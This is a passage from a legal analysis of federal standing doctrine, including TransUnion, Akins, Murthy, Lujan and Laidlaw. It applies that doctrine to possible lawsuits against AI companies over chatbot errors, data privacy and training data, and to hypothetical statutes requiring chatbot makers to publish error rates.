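Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, but she would have left it largely to Congress to decide what counts as one. In her view, judges should override a right to sue only when Congress could not reasonably have thought the suit would help compensate or prevent a harm. She asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

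The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, similarly objects in its summary, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, that the ruling denies standing to people whom a company has put in danger of the harms the statute was meant to prevent. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* argues for deferring to the underlying law, a view that is also hard to reconcile with the majority's position.

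Kavanaugh based his reply on the separation of powers. If Congress could let unharmed people sue, he argued, private plaintiffs and their lawyers would decide how strictly to enforce the law, a choice the Constitution gives to the executive branch. Those plaintiffs and lawyers are not accountable to voters and have no duty to pursue the public interest. He also thought Congress could draft around Thomas's distinction by declaring that every American has an individual right to clean air and water, and letting each of them collect $100 from any business that breaks a pollution law anywhere in the country.

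The worry about drafting is fair, but *TransUnion* illustrates it poorly, because the alerts concerned named people and the company kept its files to sell reports from them. Thomas's copyright example is also awkward for the majority, which would presumably answer that copying someone's work invades a kind of property, a harm with its own long history.

The majority and Thomas's dissent are closer on damage to public knowledge than they appear. Thomas would also turn away an unharmed plaintiff enforcing a duty owed to the community, and a law requiring AI companies to keep public debate accurate would create such a duty. His approach would help that plaintiff only if Congress made the duty one owed to each user. Neither opinion would allow a suit based on societal harm in Smuha's sense.

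### What an AI system could do and what it did

In 2025 and 2026, federal judges had to decide several cases about what AI companies might do with people's data. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called businesses' customer service lines sued Google over a product the businesses used. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws* says the product provides a virtual agent that talks to callers. It also transcribes calls and suggests replies to human staff. The callers argued that Google was an outsider listening to their calls, in violation of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law. Google compared its product to a tape recorder.

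On 10 February 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case. She held that a software provider counts as a third party if it has the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit, so the callers did not have to allege that Google had actually done so (Goodwin, *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims*, 2025).

The judge in *Ambriz* was interpreting the California statute, so her ruling is not a way around *TransUnion*. Aiello points out in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that the judge was deciding whether the callers had stated a claim, not whether they had standing. Aiello expects defendants in the dozen or more similar suits to raise standing next, which they can do at any stage. The callers could reasonably answer that people have long expected phone calls to be private, but capability alone is a weak basis for a concrete injury.

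Six months later, in *Popa v. Microsoft*, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected an analogy to traditional privacy claims. Ashley Popa had browsed a pet supplies website that used a Microsoft tool to record visitors' clicks, mouse movements and typing, so that the site's owner could replay each visit. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Judge Rakoff, writing for the court, compared the tool to a shop assistant who watches customers to see which aisles are popular. He wrote that it had gathered at most "her pet-store preferences and her street name", which was nothing like the highly offensive intrusions that the traditional claims covered.

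Popa argued that the breach was itself an injury because the statute protected her privacy. Rakoff rejected this as a return to the law before *TransUnion*. He wrote that earlier courts had recognised four privacy claims but no general right to privacy, so a plaintiff must compare her experience with one of the four.

Suits over tracking can still proceed after the ruling. According to the National Law Review, a judge in 2026 allowed *Krzyzek v. OpenX* to continue because the plaintiffs alleged that the company had collected sensitive browsing activity without their consent. That judge and others have treated *Popa* as an application of existing law to weak facts, so the quality of the allegation seems to matter more than the type of technology.

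In *Thele v. Google*, two users sued after Google turned on its generative AI assistant, Gemini, by default in Gmail and other products. They objected that Gemini "could have" found financial, medical or employment details in their messages. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case in July 2026 (Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026). The lawyer Vivian Wen explains that the users had not identified any personal data that Gemini had accessed or used. The judge let them amend their complaint, so they may still identify such data (MLex, *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge*, 2026).

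A study of error rates would have the same weakness in a chatbot user's complaint. The European Broadcasting Union's study is good evidence of what AI assistants tended to do in 2025, but it does not show what any of them told a particular plaintiff.

### News articles in a training set

Publishers have had more success under *TransUnion*, because they can compare their injury to a traditional property claim. In February 2024 the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). They alleged that OpenAI had stripped authors' names, titles and copyright details from their articles before training ChatGPT on them.

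Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now* quotes her doubt that removing such details, "absent dissemination", resembled any harm that courts had traditionally recognised. Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) compares the altered articles, which sat unseen in OpenAI's training data, to the unseen alerts in the *TransUnion* credit files.

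Three months later Rakoff, in the same New York district court, let a similar claim by The Intercept go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he accepted that the right was fairly new but found that violating it caused the kind of harm "long recognized in copyright suits". Rakoff also turned Popa away using the same test, and both outcomes depended on how good a historical comparison the plaintiff could offer. McMahon had compared the missing credits to an unsent letter, while Rakoff compared them to copying. The test doesn't specify which comparison a judge should choose, which supports Thomas's complaint that it leaves too much to judges.

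Raw Story and AlterNet appealed, raising both standing and whether they should at least have been allowed to examine OpenAI's records for evidence that it had disseminated their articles (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). On 4 December 2026 the appeals court vacated the dismissal and sent the case back, according to *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (McDermott, 2026). Accounts differ on how far the ruling went. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judges held by two to one that the publishers had plausibly alleged a real injury. *Droit d'auteur* (Libnanews, 2026) describes the ruling as permission to rewrite the complaint.

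The decision weakens a defence that AI companies' lawyers had been promoting. In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026) had called McMahon's dismissal an early signal. They were writing about a different part of the DMCA, which forbids bypassing paywalls, logins and other controls on access to copyrighted work, as some publishers allege AI companies' scraping bots do. Vandevelde and colleagues argue that gaining access to a work is not a traditional copyright injury, so a publisher that alleges nothing more lacks standing. That argument does not depend on McMahon's ruling, and in April 2026 they knew of no court that had directly decided it in an AI case. They recommend raising standing early because it can end a suit before the company has to hand over technical records.

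### A $100 statute for chatbot users

Suppose Congress made the chatbot's maker pay every user $100 if it failed to take reasonable care over accuracy. The company would owe 100 million users $10 billion, which is 200 times what they lost. This law is very close to Kavanaugh's clean air example. Limiting the payment to users would not solve the standing problem, because he applied the same rule to any subclass of citizens who suffered no distinct harm of their own. A state court could be more receptive to such a suit because Article III does not bind it.

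To see who could collect in federal court, suppose we also knew what happened to each user. The chatbot gave careless false answers to 40 million people. Ten million of them acted on one, and five million of those lost an average of $10 each, which adds up to the original $50 million. All of these figures, including the total, are invented.

The 60 million users who received no false answer would get nothing because the risk they faced never came about, as with the woman who drove home safely.

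Another 30 million users were told something false but did not act on it. Defamation law does not help them. Their nearest traditional claim is misrepresentation, which covers fraud and some careless misstatements, but it generally requires that the listener relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Many of these users may believe the wrong date, and some may repeat it to friends, but they are in much the same position as the people who received TransUnion's confusing letters and could not show that they had relied on them.

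The five million who acted on a false answer without losing money are the hard case. One of them might have spent an afternoon travelling to an office that was closed. As Rakoff noted, appeals courts disagree about how close the historical match must be. Some check whether the plaintiff's harm satisfies each element of the old claim, and they might reject her because she lost no money. Others ask only whether the harm is similar in kind, so a wasted afternoon could be enough. A statute might make a difference here, since judges are supposed to give some weight to Congress's view that a real but previously unprotected harm deserves a remedy.

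The five million who lost money have standing, and the statute would give them $100 each instead of $10, or $500 million in total. It does not matter that they had not noticed the loss, because Kavanaugh's remark about the surprise cheque concerned people who had only been at risk. Under the statute, they also would not have to prove the amount, because Kavanaugh accepted that a plaintiff can recover for a harm that has happened but is hard to measure.

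Every member of a class must have standing to recover damages, but in reality nobody knows which users belong in which group. TransUnion and the plaintiffs could agree on the number 1,853 because it depended on whether the company had sent a report to a business. A chatbot company's logs might show who received a false answer, but they would rarely show whether the user believed it, checked it elsewhere or paid a late fee because of it, and the $100 would not supply that evidence.

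Users could ask for an order requiring more care in future, since a sufficiently serious risk of harm can be enough for standing to seek one. But Judge Wise ruled that the Gemini users lacked standing to seek an order, partly because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. Chatbot users can likewise stop using the chatbot.

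## Voters and readers as plaintiffs: FEC v. Akins and Murthy v. Missouri

Federal courts sometimes let a plaintiff sue over a loss shared with every other voter. In *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue because they could not see records they believed election law required a lobbying organisation to make public. They did not have to show that they had lost money or would have voted differently. *Akins* is probably the most useful precedent for suing over the quality of public information, although it covers less than it may seem to.

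James Akins and five other voters complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, about the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC). AIPAC promotes good relations between the United States and Israel, and the voters often opposed its views. Under the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, a group that raises or spends more than $1,000 a year to influence federal elections can count as a "political committee", which must report its spending and name everyone who gives it more than $200 a year. The voters said AIPAC was a political committee and had not made these disclosures. AIPAC replied that the spending in question went on communicating with its own members, which the Act exempts. The FEC thought most of these people were not really members, but it dismissed the complaint because electing candidates was not AIPAC's major purpose.

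The Act lets anyone complain to the FEC and lets "any party aggrieved" by a dismissal ask a court to review it. The voters asked for review, and the FEC argued that they lacked standing.

### A loss that every voter shared

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for six justices, held that the voters' inability to obtain AIPAC's donor lists and campaign spending figures was an injury in fact. He saw no reason to doubt that the records would help them judge candidates, especially those AIPAC had supported. The Court had already accepted similar injuries in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which involved information on available housing, and in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), which involved the records of a committee that vetted candidates for judgeships.

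Breyer thought the FEC's strongest argument was that the suit raised a generalized grievance, since every voter in the country lacked the same records. He answered that a widely shared harm can still be concrete. Widely shared harms are often abstract, as when people complain only that someone is breaking the law, but judges turn such complaints away because they are abstract, not because many people share them. Breyer's examples of concrete, widely shared harms were a mass accident and a law that stops large numbers of people from voting. He put the missing records in the same category because they related directly to voting, "the most basic of political rights".

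The FEC also argued that, because it can choose which cases to pursue, it might have taken no action against AIPAC even if it had read the law as the voters did. The Court held that this did not defeat standing. A person harmed by an official decision that rests on a legal mistake can ask for a new decision, even if officials may reach the same result for a different reason. The voters did not get any records from the ruling, because the justices sent the case back for the FEC to reconsider, under new rules, whether AIPAC had been communicating with its members.

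Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas. He thought Breyer had left out half the test, because an injury must also be particularized. If a thousand people burn their arms in an accident, he wrote, each has a separate injury because they are different arms. But Akins, he argued, lacked a description of AIPAC's activities in exactly the same way as everyone else. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Court had denied standing to Richardson, who wanted the Central Intelligence Agency to publish its spending because he believed the Constitution required it. Breyer distinguished that case as one about taxpayers, but Scalia pointed out that Richardson had also said he needed the figures in order to vote.

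Scalia's larger worry was that the voters were asking a court to make an agency act against somebody else, a choice he thought the Constitution leaves to the president. On the majority's reasoning, he argued, Congress could let any interested person manage the enforcement of any law that requires someone to file a public document.

Scalia's point about the burnt arms is hard to answer. Perhaps the best reply is that although the missing list is the same for everyone, each voter has her own ballot and must cast it with less information than the law entitles her to. But Richardson could have made the same argument. Akins, unlike Richardson, had a statute that Congress had passed to give voters this kind of information, and Breyer relied heavily on that difference. Scalia thought it should not matter whether a right comes from a statute or the Constitution.

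### Murthy v. Missouri and the "right to listen"

The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) had no such statute and relied on the First Amendment. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. An appeals court ordered the officials not to coerce or significantly encourage platforms to suppress protected speech. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three because none of the plaintiffs had standing.

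Platforms had restricted posts by all five users who sued in Murthy v. Missouri, so the users' main difficulty was proving causation. They had sued officials, but the platforms had removed the posts and had their own rules and reasons for enforcing them. The platforms had also begun to restrict the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the officials sent the messages at issue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it.

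Hardly any of the plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri could trace the restrictions on their posts to pressure from federal officials. Three doctors complained about restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn but pointed to conversations between the White House and Facebook. Jim Hoft, who ran a news website, blamed the Federal Bureau of Investigation for Twitter's policy on hacked material, but by his own account Twitter had applied a different rule, on private and intimate images. Jill Hines, a health care activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had started to restrict her before almost all of its contacts with the officials.

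Even Hines could not show that the officials were likely to get platforms to restrict her posts again, which she had to show because the plaintiffs wanted an order rather than damages. By the time she sued in 2022, the officials were contacting the platforms much less. The plaintiffs said they now censored themselves, but the Court answered that people cannot create standing by harming themselves out of fear of something that may not happen. An order against the officials would also leave the platforms free to keep removing posts.

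A reader who blames AI companies for the state of the web would have similar trouble showing causation. She usually finds AI-generated text on a site whose owner chose to publish it. A judge could not use an estimate of how much AI text the web contains, such as the one by Visokay and colleagues, to determine which company's model produced the page that misled the reader.

The plaintiffs in *Murthy* also argued that they were injured as readers, because the First Amendment protects their interest in reading what other people post. This "right to listen" is the closest that a Supreme Court case has come to a claim about the information environment as a whole. Barrett called the theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any social media user sue over the censorship of anyone whose posts she said she wanted to read. Barrett wrote that a listener has standing only if she has a concrete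 and specific connection to the speaker. She cited *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors had invited a particular Belgian scholar whom the government would not let into the country.

The users replied that they needed uncensored social media for their work as scientists, pundits and activists. The argument failed because they could not name a removed post whose absence had caused them identifiable harm. The states said they had an interest in hearing from their citizens, but they did not name any speakers or topics they had been unable to follow.

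### A list of donors and a healthy supply of information

Both groups of plaintiffs said they knew less than they should, a complaint millions of others could have made. But Akins could name the documents he wanted, the organisation that had them and the statute that, on his reading, required their publication, so a judge could tell what he was missing and how to remedy it. The readers in *Murthy* wanted a supply of posts free from official pressure. Nobody knows which posts they would have seen without that pressure, so a judge could not say what any of them had missed.

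A citizen who sues because AI has made public debate less accurate is in a position like that of the *Murthy* plaintiffs. Hers is worse in one respect, because the First Amendment restrains governments and gives her no claim against a private company. If Congress declared that everyone has a right to a reliable information environment, that right would resemble the universal right to clean air that Justice Brett Kavanaugh used as a warning in *TransUnion*, and a judge would still have no way to tell what she personally was missing. Congress could avoid that problem by giving her a right to a specified document instead.

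### Voter records after TransUnion

*TransUnion* did not overrule *Akins*. Kavanaugh distinguished the earlier case partly because it involved a public-disclosure law, but he added that the *TransUnion* plaintiffs had identified no "downstream consequences" of the defective mailings. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether a person who is refused a public record must also show that the refusal harmed her in some further way.

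Many of the recent cases involve one plaintiff, the Public Interest Legal Foundation (PILF), a conservative group that asks states for their voter records. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires most states to let the public inspect records about how they keep their voter lists accurate. In 2017 Pennsylvania disclosed that a computer fault at its transport department had let ineligible people register to vote. PILF asked for the records, received only some of them and sued.

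Judge Marjorie Rendell (2025), in *Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Secretary Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, held that PILF lacked standing. Under the Third Circuit's test, a refusal to disclose information must have an adverse effect on the plaintiff that is connected to the interest Congress wanted to protect. Congress had passed this Act mainly to help more people vote, and the public records were only one part of it. Rendell added that a plaintiff would easily have standing under a law whose essence is disclosure, such as the Freedom of Information Act, because Congress meant that law to protect access to information. The Third Circuit withdrew this opinion four days later because it had issued it too early, and filed an amended opinion with the same result.

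Another appeals court ruled against PILF in a similar case from Michigan. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear PILF's appeals in the Pennsylvania case, *PILF v. Schmidt*, and the Michigan case, *PILF v. Benson* (Stohr 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Group's Bid to See More State Voter Data*). PILF had asked the justices directly whether *TransUnion* overruled the Court's earlier cases on public records (SCOTUSblog, *Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Schmidt*). That question is still open, because a refusal to hear a case does not endorse the decision below.

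The disagreement has since grown. The Ninth Circuit held in 2026 that PILF did have standing and did not need to show downstream consequences. In August, Judge Diane Sykes avoided the question in *Public Interest Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Meagan Wolfe* (2026), a case from Wisconsin, by treating the state's $12,500 fee for a copy of its voter list as an ordinary financial injury. Chief Judge Michael Brennan wrote separately to describe the split and ask the Supreme Court to resolve it. He noted that *Spokeo* had cited *Akins* as a case in which the plaintiffs needed no harm beyond the one Congress had identified, which is hard to reconcile with what *TransUnion* later required.

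Nine days after Sykes's ruling, the Eighth Circuit ruled the other way in *Public Interest Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Steve Simon* (2026). PILF said that without Minnesota's voter list it could not scrutinise the state's work, educate the public or keep its own knowledge up to date, and that it had to divert staff from other projects. The judges rejected all four alleged harms. They held that a "purely informational injury" is never concrete, and that Congress had not passed the Act to support an out-of-state group's educational work. PILF had admitted that it could get the list by recruiting any registered Minnesota voter to join its request.

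More rulings may follow. Utah (2026) argued in a June appeal brief that plaintiffs must show downstream consequences even under public disclosure laws. In a separate case against the White House budget office, Campaign Legal Center (2026) argued that narrowing this kind of standing would make government less transparent and accountable.

The split may matter less for an ordinary voter than for an organisation such as PILF. The Eighth Circuit accepted that Akins had standing because the records bore directly on his vote and campaign finance law exists to protect voters from corruption. A plaintiff who can say how she would use the information, and whom the law was meant to help, has a reasonable chance of establishing standing on either side of the split.

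### Candidates, newspapers and encyclopedias

Some people may have a greater stake in public information than the average reader. In January 2026, the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a political candidate in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*. Illinois counts postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day if voters posted them in time. Michael Bost, a congressman who had won his last election with 75% of the vote, argued that federal law forbids this. The lower courts had dismissed his suit because he could not show that late ballots were likely to hurt him.

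Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that Bost did not have to show that, because a candidate has a personal stake in how officials count the votes in his own election, whether he wins or loses. Roberts compared candidates to runners in a 100-metre race that the organisers extend to 105 metres. Every runner loses the chance to win the race they entered, even those who would do better over the longer distance. He added that an inaccurate count damages the winner's legitimacy, a form of reputational harm. He considered the candidate's interest different in kind from voters' general interest in an accurate count.

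Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. She argued that the interest in a fair election belongs to the whole public, and that voters, if anything, have more at stake than candidates. Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed that Bost had standing, but only because his campaign was paying people to watch the late count. She objected to a "bespoke standing rule for candidates" and noted that the Court had refused to make special rules for others, including legislators, taxpayers, animal enthusiasts and doctors.

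A newspaper, a scientist or an encyclopedia might try to use *Bost* against an AI company. They depend on accurate public information more than most people do, and their reputations suffer when readers stop trusting what they read. But the majority limited its ruling to candidates who challenge the rules for counting votes in their own elections. The law sets those rules, and they produce an official result that belongs to the candidate. No law sets rules for how a newspaper and a chatbot compete to be believed, and that competition has no official result, so a judge has no way to decide that someone made it unfair. The scientists in *Murthy* had already tried unsuccessfully to rely on their profession.

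Barrett's narrower reasoning may be more useful to them. She relied on *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which conventional alfalfa farmers had standing to challenge the deregulation of a genetically modified variety because there was a reasonable probability that the modified gene would spread to their crops and they were already paying for measures to prevent it. An encyclopedia that pays staff to keep AI-generated falsehoods out of its articles could similarly argue that the falsehoods are likely to spread to its sources and that it already pays to guard against them. It would be a stronger plaintiff than a scientist who only finds the literature less reliable than before, because it could document what it had spent.

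The analogy has weaknesses. The farmers were challenging one decision about one crop, but false text reaches an encyclopedia from many models and many websites. A judge might also decide that the encyclopedia had chosen to spend the money, a problem that advocacy groups often face. And the encyclopedia would need to find a legal duty that the AI company had broken.

A newspaper can have a more ordinary injury, for example if a chatbot attributes an invented story to it or draws away paying readers with a false summary. It can then sue over its own reputation or sales without claiming any special status. But a remedy for those losses would do little for the misinformed readers.

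### A duty to publish error rates

After *Akins*, legislators can help people establish standing by giving them a right to a document. Suppose Congress required large AI companies to publish how often their chatbots answer questions wrongly, broken down by subject, and let any user sue for an order against a company that didn't. The user in the chatbot example could sue if the company had not published its error rate on fees and deadlines, and the missing figure would be her injury. She would not have to find the false answer or show that she had believed it. The company's failure to publish would have caused the injury, and an order to publish would repair it.

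A disclosure statute is probably the most likely route to federal standing for a user with this kind of complaint, but its details would matter. Given the voter record cases, Congress should make disclosure the statute's main purpose and say whom the figures are for, such as people deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answer. The user should ask for the figure before suing and explain what she would do with it. She could say that she would check answers about deadlines herself if the chatbot often got them wrong, which is the downstream consequence Congress would have had in mind.

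She would have a harder time enforcing a duty to publish summaries of training data. Knowing which websites a model was trained on would not help most users decide whether to trust its answer about a late fee. A publisher who suspects that the model was trained on its articles, or a researcher who studies bias, could explain much more easily why the summary matters to them.

The law should also let courts order publication and award lawyers' fees, rather than rely on fixed payments to every user. Fees are needed because no user would sue at her own expense for an order worth even less to her than the 50 cents she loses in a year. Fixed payments would bring back the problem from *TransUnion*, because most users would never have looked at the figures and could not show a concrete harm.

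A company could still argue that a consumer's interest in error rates is less important than the interest in voting that Breyer stressed in *Akins*. That argument is not very strong, because *Havens Realty* was about housing. Scalia's objection to private control of a public agency would mostly disappear if users sued the company directly, but his objection that everyone lacks the same document would remain. Thomas joined that dissent and is still on the Court. A company could also point to journalists' published tests of chatbots and argue, as Brennan did about Wisconsin's voter list, that a plaintiff who can get the information elsewhere has not really lost it. It would probably also claim that a duty to publish violates its freedom of speech, which is a separate question from standing.

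The AI transparency laws in California and New York mostly leave enforcement to officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they fail to do so. Some employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, but that right does not extend to readers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on the attorney general and gives private persons no right to sue.

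Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, but it has no enforcement clause of its own. A private plaintiff could try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws, but she must have lost money or property as a result. That excludes someone whose only complaint is that she could not read the summary. None of these laws requires a company to publish how often its chatbot is wrong.

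Even a well-drafted disclosure duty would not require accurate answers. A company that published an error rate of 20% would have complied, and its users would keep getting the same answers. Some might switch to a better chatbot, and embarrassment might push the company to improve, but a court could not order it to. The company would also have an incentive to test its chatbot on easy questions, so the law would need to specify the test. Published figures could still help in other lawsuits. Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI partly because he could not show that the company had been negligent, and a table of competitors' error rates would have given him a starting point for showing it.

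## Environmental citizen suits: from Lujan to Laidlaw and after

Environmental law goes further than a duty to publish error rates would, because it limits the pollution itself and lets private people enforce the limit through citizen suits. The plaintiff asks a judge to order the polluter to comply and to pay penalties to the government. She does not have to prove how much money she lost, but in federal court she needs an injury of her own, and the Supreme Court has been inconsistent about what counts as one.

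Virginia C. Thomas's *Who's going to sue*, a column in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, traces the idea of citizen suits to Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Congress adopted it in the Clean Air Act of 1970, although Senator Edmund Muskie, who steered the bill, reportedly hated it at first. More than 20 federal environmental statutes have since included similar provisions. Flynn and Barsa (2022) explain in *State Citizen Suits, Standing, and the Underutilization of State Environmental Law* that federal agencies could not keep up with violations, so Congress let citizens sue polluters and the agencies that failed to act.

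### How the Clean Water Act lets citizens sue

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit with numerical limits on pollutants such as mercury. It must measure its own discharges and report them to the regulator, and the public can read the reports. A resident can therefore find a violation by comparing the reports with the permit. Because the limit is a number, she does not have to prove that the extra mercury poisoned anyone, which would be very difficult for a pollutant that builds up slowly and comes from several places.

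The Act's *Citizen suits* provision in the U.S. Code requires her to notify the company, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 60 days before she sues. *An Analysis of Citizen Suit Provisions in Federal Environmental Law* (Agu, Covington and colleagues, 2025) explains that the wait gives the company a chance to comply and the government a chance to bring its own case. If officials have already gone to court and are "diligently prosecuting" the violation, she cannot start a separate suit, although she may join theirs if it is in federal court.

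If she wins, the judge can order the factory to comply and to pay penalties to the US Treasury. This suits a diffuse harm because nobody has to work out what each resident lost or send thousands of small payments. The judge can also order the factory to pay her lawyers and expert witnesses, so she can afford to bring a case that earns her nothing.

The Act thus addresses most of the obstacles that would stop a chatbot user from suing. The permit creates a legal duty, the factory's reports provide the evidence, and the fees pay for the lawsuit. The remaining obstacle is injury. The Act's wording is broad, allowing people to sue if they have an interest that a violation "may" adversely affect, but Congress does not have final authority over who may sue in federal court.

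### Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult other officials before they fund projects that might endanger a species. In 1986 the government adopted a rule exempting projects in foreign countries from this duty. Defenders of Wildlife and other conservation groups challenged the rule under a provision that allows "any person" to sue over a violation of the Act. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the groups lacked standing.

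The groups relied on two members. Joyce Kelly had travelled to Egypt in 1986 and hoped to return to see the Nile crocodile. She believed American-backed work on the Aswan High Dam was threatening the species. Amy Skilbred had visited the site of a development project in Sri Lanka in 1981 and hoped to go back to see elephants and leopards. When a lawyer asked when she would go, she said there was a civil war on and it would not be next year. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted that wanting to see an animal is a genuine interest, even for purely aesthetic reasons. But he held that "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury.

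The groups also argued more broadly that anyone who uses part of an ecosystem could sue over damage to another part of it, however far away, and that anyone with a professional interest in an endangered species could sue over a threat to it anywhere in the world. Scalia answered that the second theory would let an elephant keeper at the Bronx Zoo challenge the project in Sri Lanka.

The most important part of the opinion is about the words "any person". An appeals court had held that Congress gave everyone a right to have officials follow the consultation procedure, so a breach injured everyone. Scalia rejected this because the Constitution gives the president the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". If Congress could turn the public's interest in lawful government into a right belonging to each citizen, he argued, it could transfer that duty from the president to the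 courts. He had made a similar argument as an appeals judge in 1983. According to *What's Standing After Lujan*, a 1992 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Scalia thought plaintiffs should often lack standing when they complain that an agency has failed to regulate somebody else.

The argument has a gap, because requiring a personal injury limits how many people can sue but does not make any one suit less intrusive. If Kelly had bought a plane ticket to Cairo, she would have come much closer to showing an imminent injury, and her suit would have interfered just as much with the president's duties. Scalia ended by saying that the injury requirement must remain "in suits against the Government, at least", which left some doubt about suits against private companies. The Court removed that doubt in *TransUnion*, where Justice Kavanaugh relied on executive power even though the defendant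 was a company.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justice David Souter, agreed that the groups had no standing but gave Congress a larger role. He wrote that Congress can "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that support a lawsuit where none was possible before, but it must at least identify the injury and connect it to the people it allows to sue. The Endangered Species Act did neither, because it let anyone sue over any violation. The Court later quoted Kennedy's view with approval in *Spokeo*, although the historical test in *TransUnion* has left Congress less room to use this power.

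### The dispute over where the injury test came from

Critics of *Lujan* say the Court invented the rule it was enforcing. *The Evolution of Standing and the Need for Foundational Realism*, a 2025 student note in the *Washington University Law Review*, finds no mention of standing or injury in fact in Article III, the debates over the Constitution, or more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. It also argues that the founders distinguished "controversies," which were disputes between particular parties, from "cases," which were any actions in which someone asked a court to vindicate a legal right, whether or not anyone opposed it.

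For much of the twentieth century, courts asked whether the plaintiff had suffered a "legal wrong" or whether a statute allowed her to sue. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, dates the change to *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), in which the Supreme Court focused instead on whether the plaintiff had suffered an injury in fact. That decision made it easier to sue without a clear statutory right, but in *Lujan* the Court used the same test to stop people whom Congress had expressly allowed to sue.

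John Roberts, now chief justice, defended *Lujan* in a 1993 law review comment. According to the student note, he replied to the historians that injury in fact is "after all, a requirement of Article III", and said that a full answer to their scholarship was beyond the scope of his comment. Scalia had cited somewhat older precedents, including a 1922 decision that turned away a citizen's challenge to the ratification of women's right to vote. But the plaintiffs in those cases mostly relied on the Constitution alone, as Scalia acknowledged. The precedents are therefore reasonable support for turning away a citizen whom no statute allows to sue, but weaker support for overriding a statute that does.

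The law professor Michael Dorf takes the criticism furthest. He writes in *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict*, published on Dorf on Law, that the whole doctrine is "made up" and that Congress should be able to set it aside. He adds that almost no other constitutional democracy limits standing so strictly. In Europe, for instance, the Aarhus Convention protects environmental groups' access to the courts.

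### Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw

In 1986 Laidlaw Environmental Services bought a hazardous waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, and obtained a permit to discharge treated water into the North Tyger River. It often exceeded the permit's limits. According to *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*, Gillman, Graber and Whittington's edited version of the Supreme Court's decision, Friends of the Earth gave notice in 1992 that it would sue. Laidlaw then asked the state to sue it first.

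According to CP&DR's *Clean Water Act*, a report in a planning newsletter, Laidlaw drafted the state's lawsuit against itself and paid the filing fee. Just before the 60 days ran out, it settled with the state for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply. The trial judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution, so Friends of the Earth could go ahead.

The judge found that Laidlaw exceeded its mercury limit 489 times and broke monitoring and reporting rules hundreds of times. Thirteen of the mercury violations came after the group sued, according to the Federalist Society's *Standing on the Shoulders of SCRAP*. At the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*, the group's lawyer put the total at 1,412 violations of all kinds. In January 1997 the judge imposed a penalty of $405,800, or about $830 for each mercury violation.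 He refused to order Laidlaw to comply because it was already complying (*Rekindling an Old Flame*, *Houston Law Review*).

He also found that the violations had caused no health risk or environmental harm. This looked like a serious problem for standing, because it was hard to see how discharges that left the river unharmed could have injured anyone who lived beside it.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for seven justices in 2000, answered that standing depends on injury to the plaintiff, not to the river. Residents had sworn that they stopped fishing, camping, swimming or picnicking along the North Tyger because they worried about pollution. Nobody disputed that Laidlaw was exceeding its discharge limits when the group sued. Ginsburg thought it entirely reasonable for people to stay away from a river under those conditions, and the activities they gave up were their injury. The residents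 therefore did not have to show that the mercury would have hurt them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back* predicted that citizen suits would become easier to bring.

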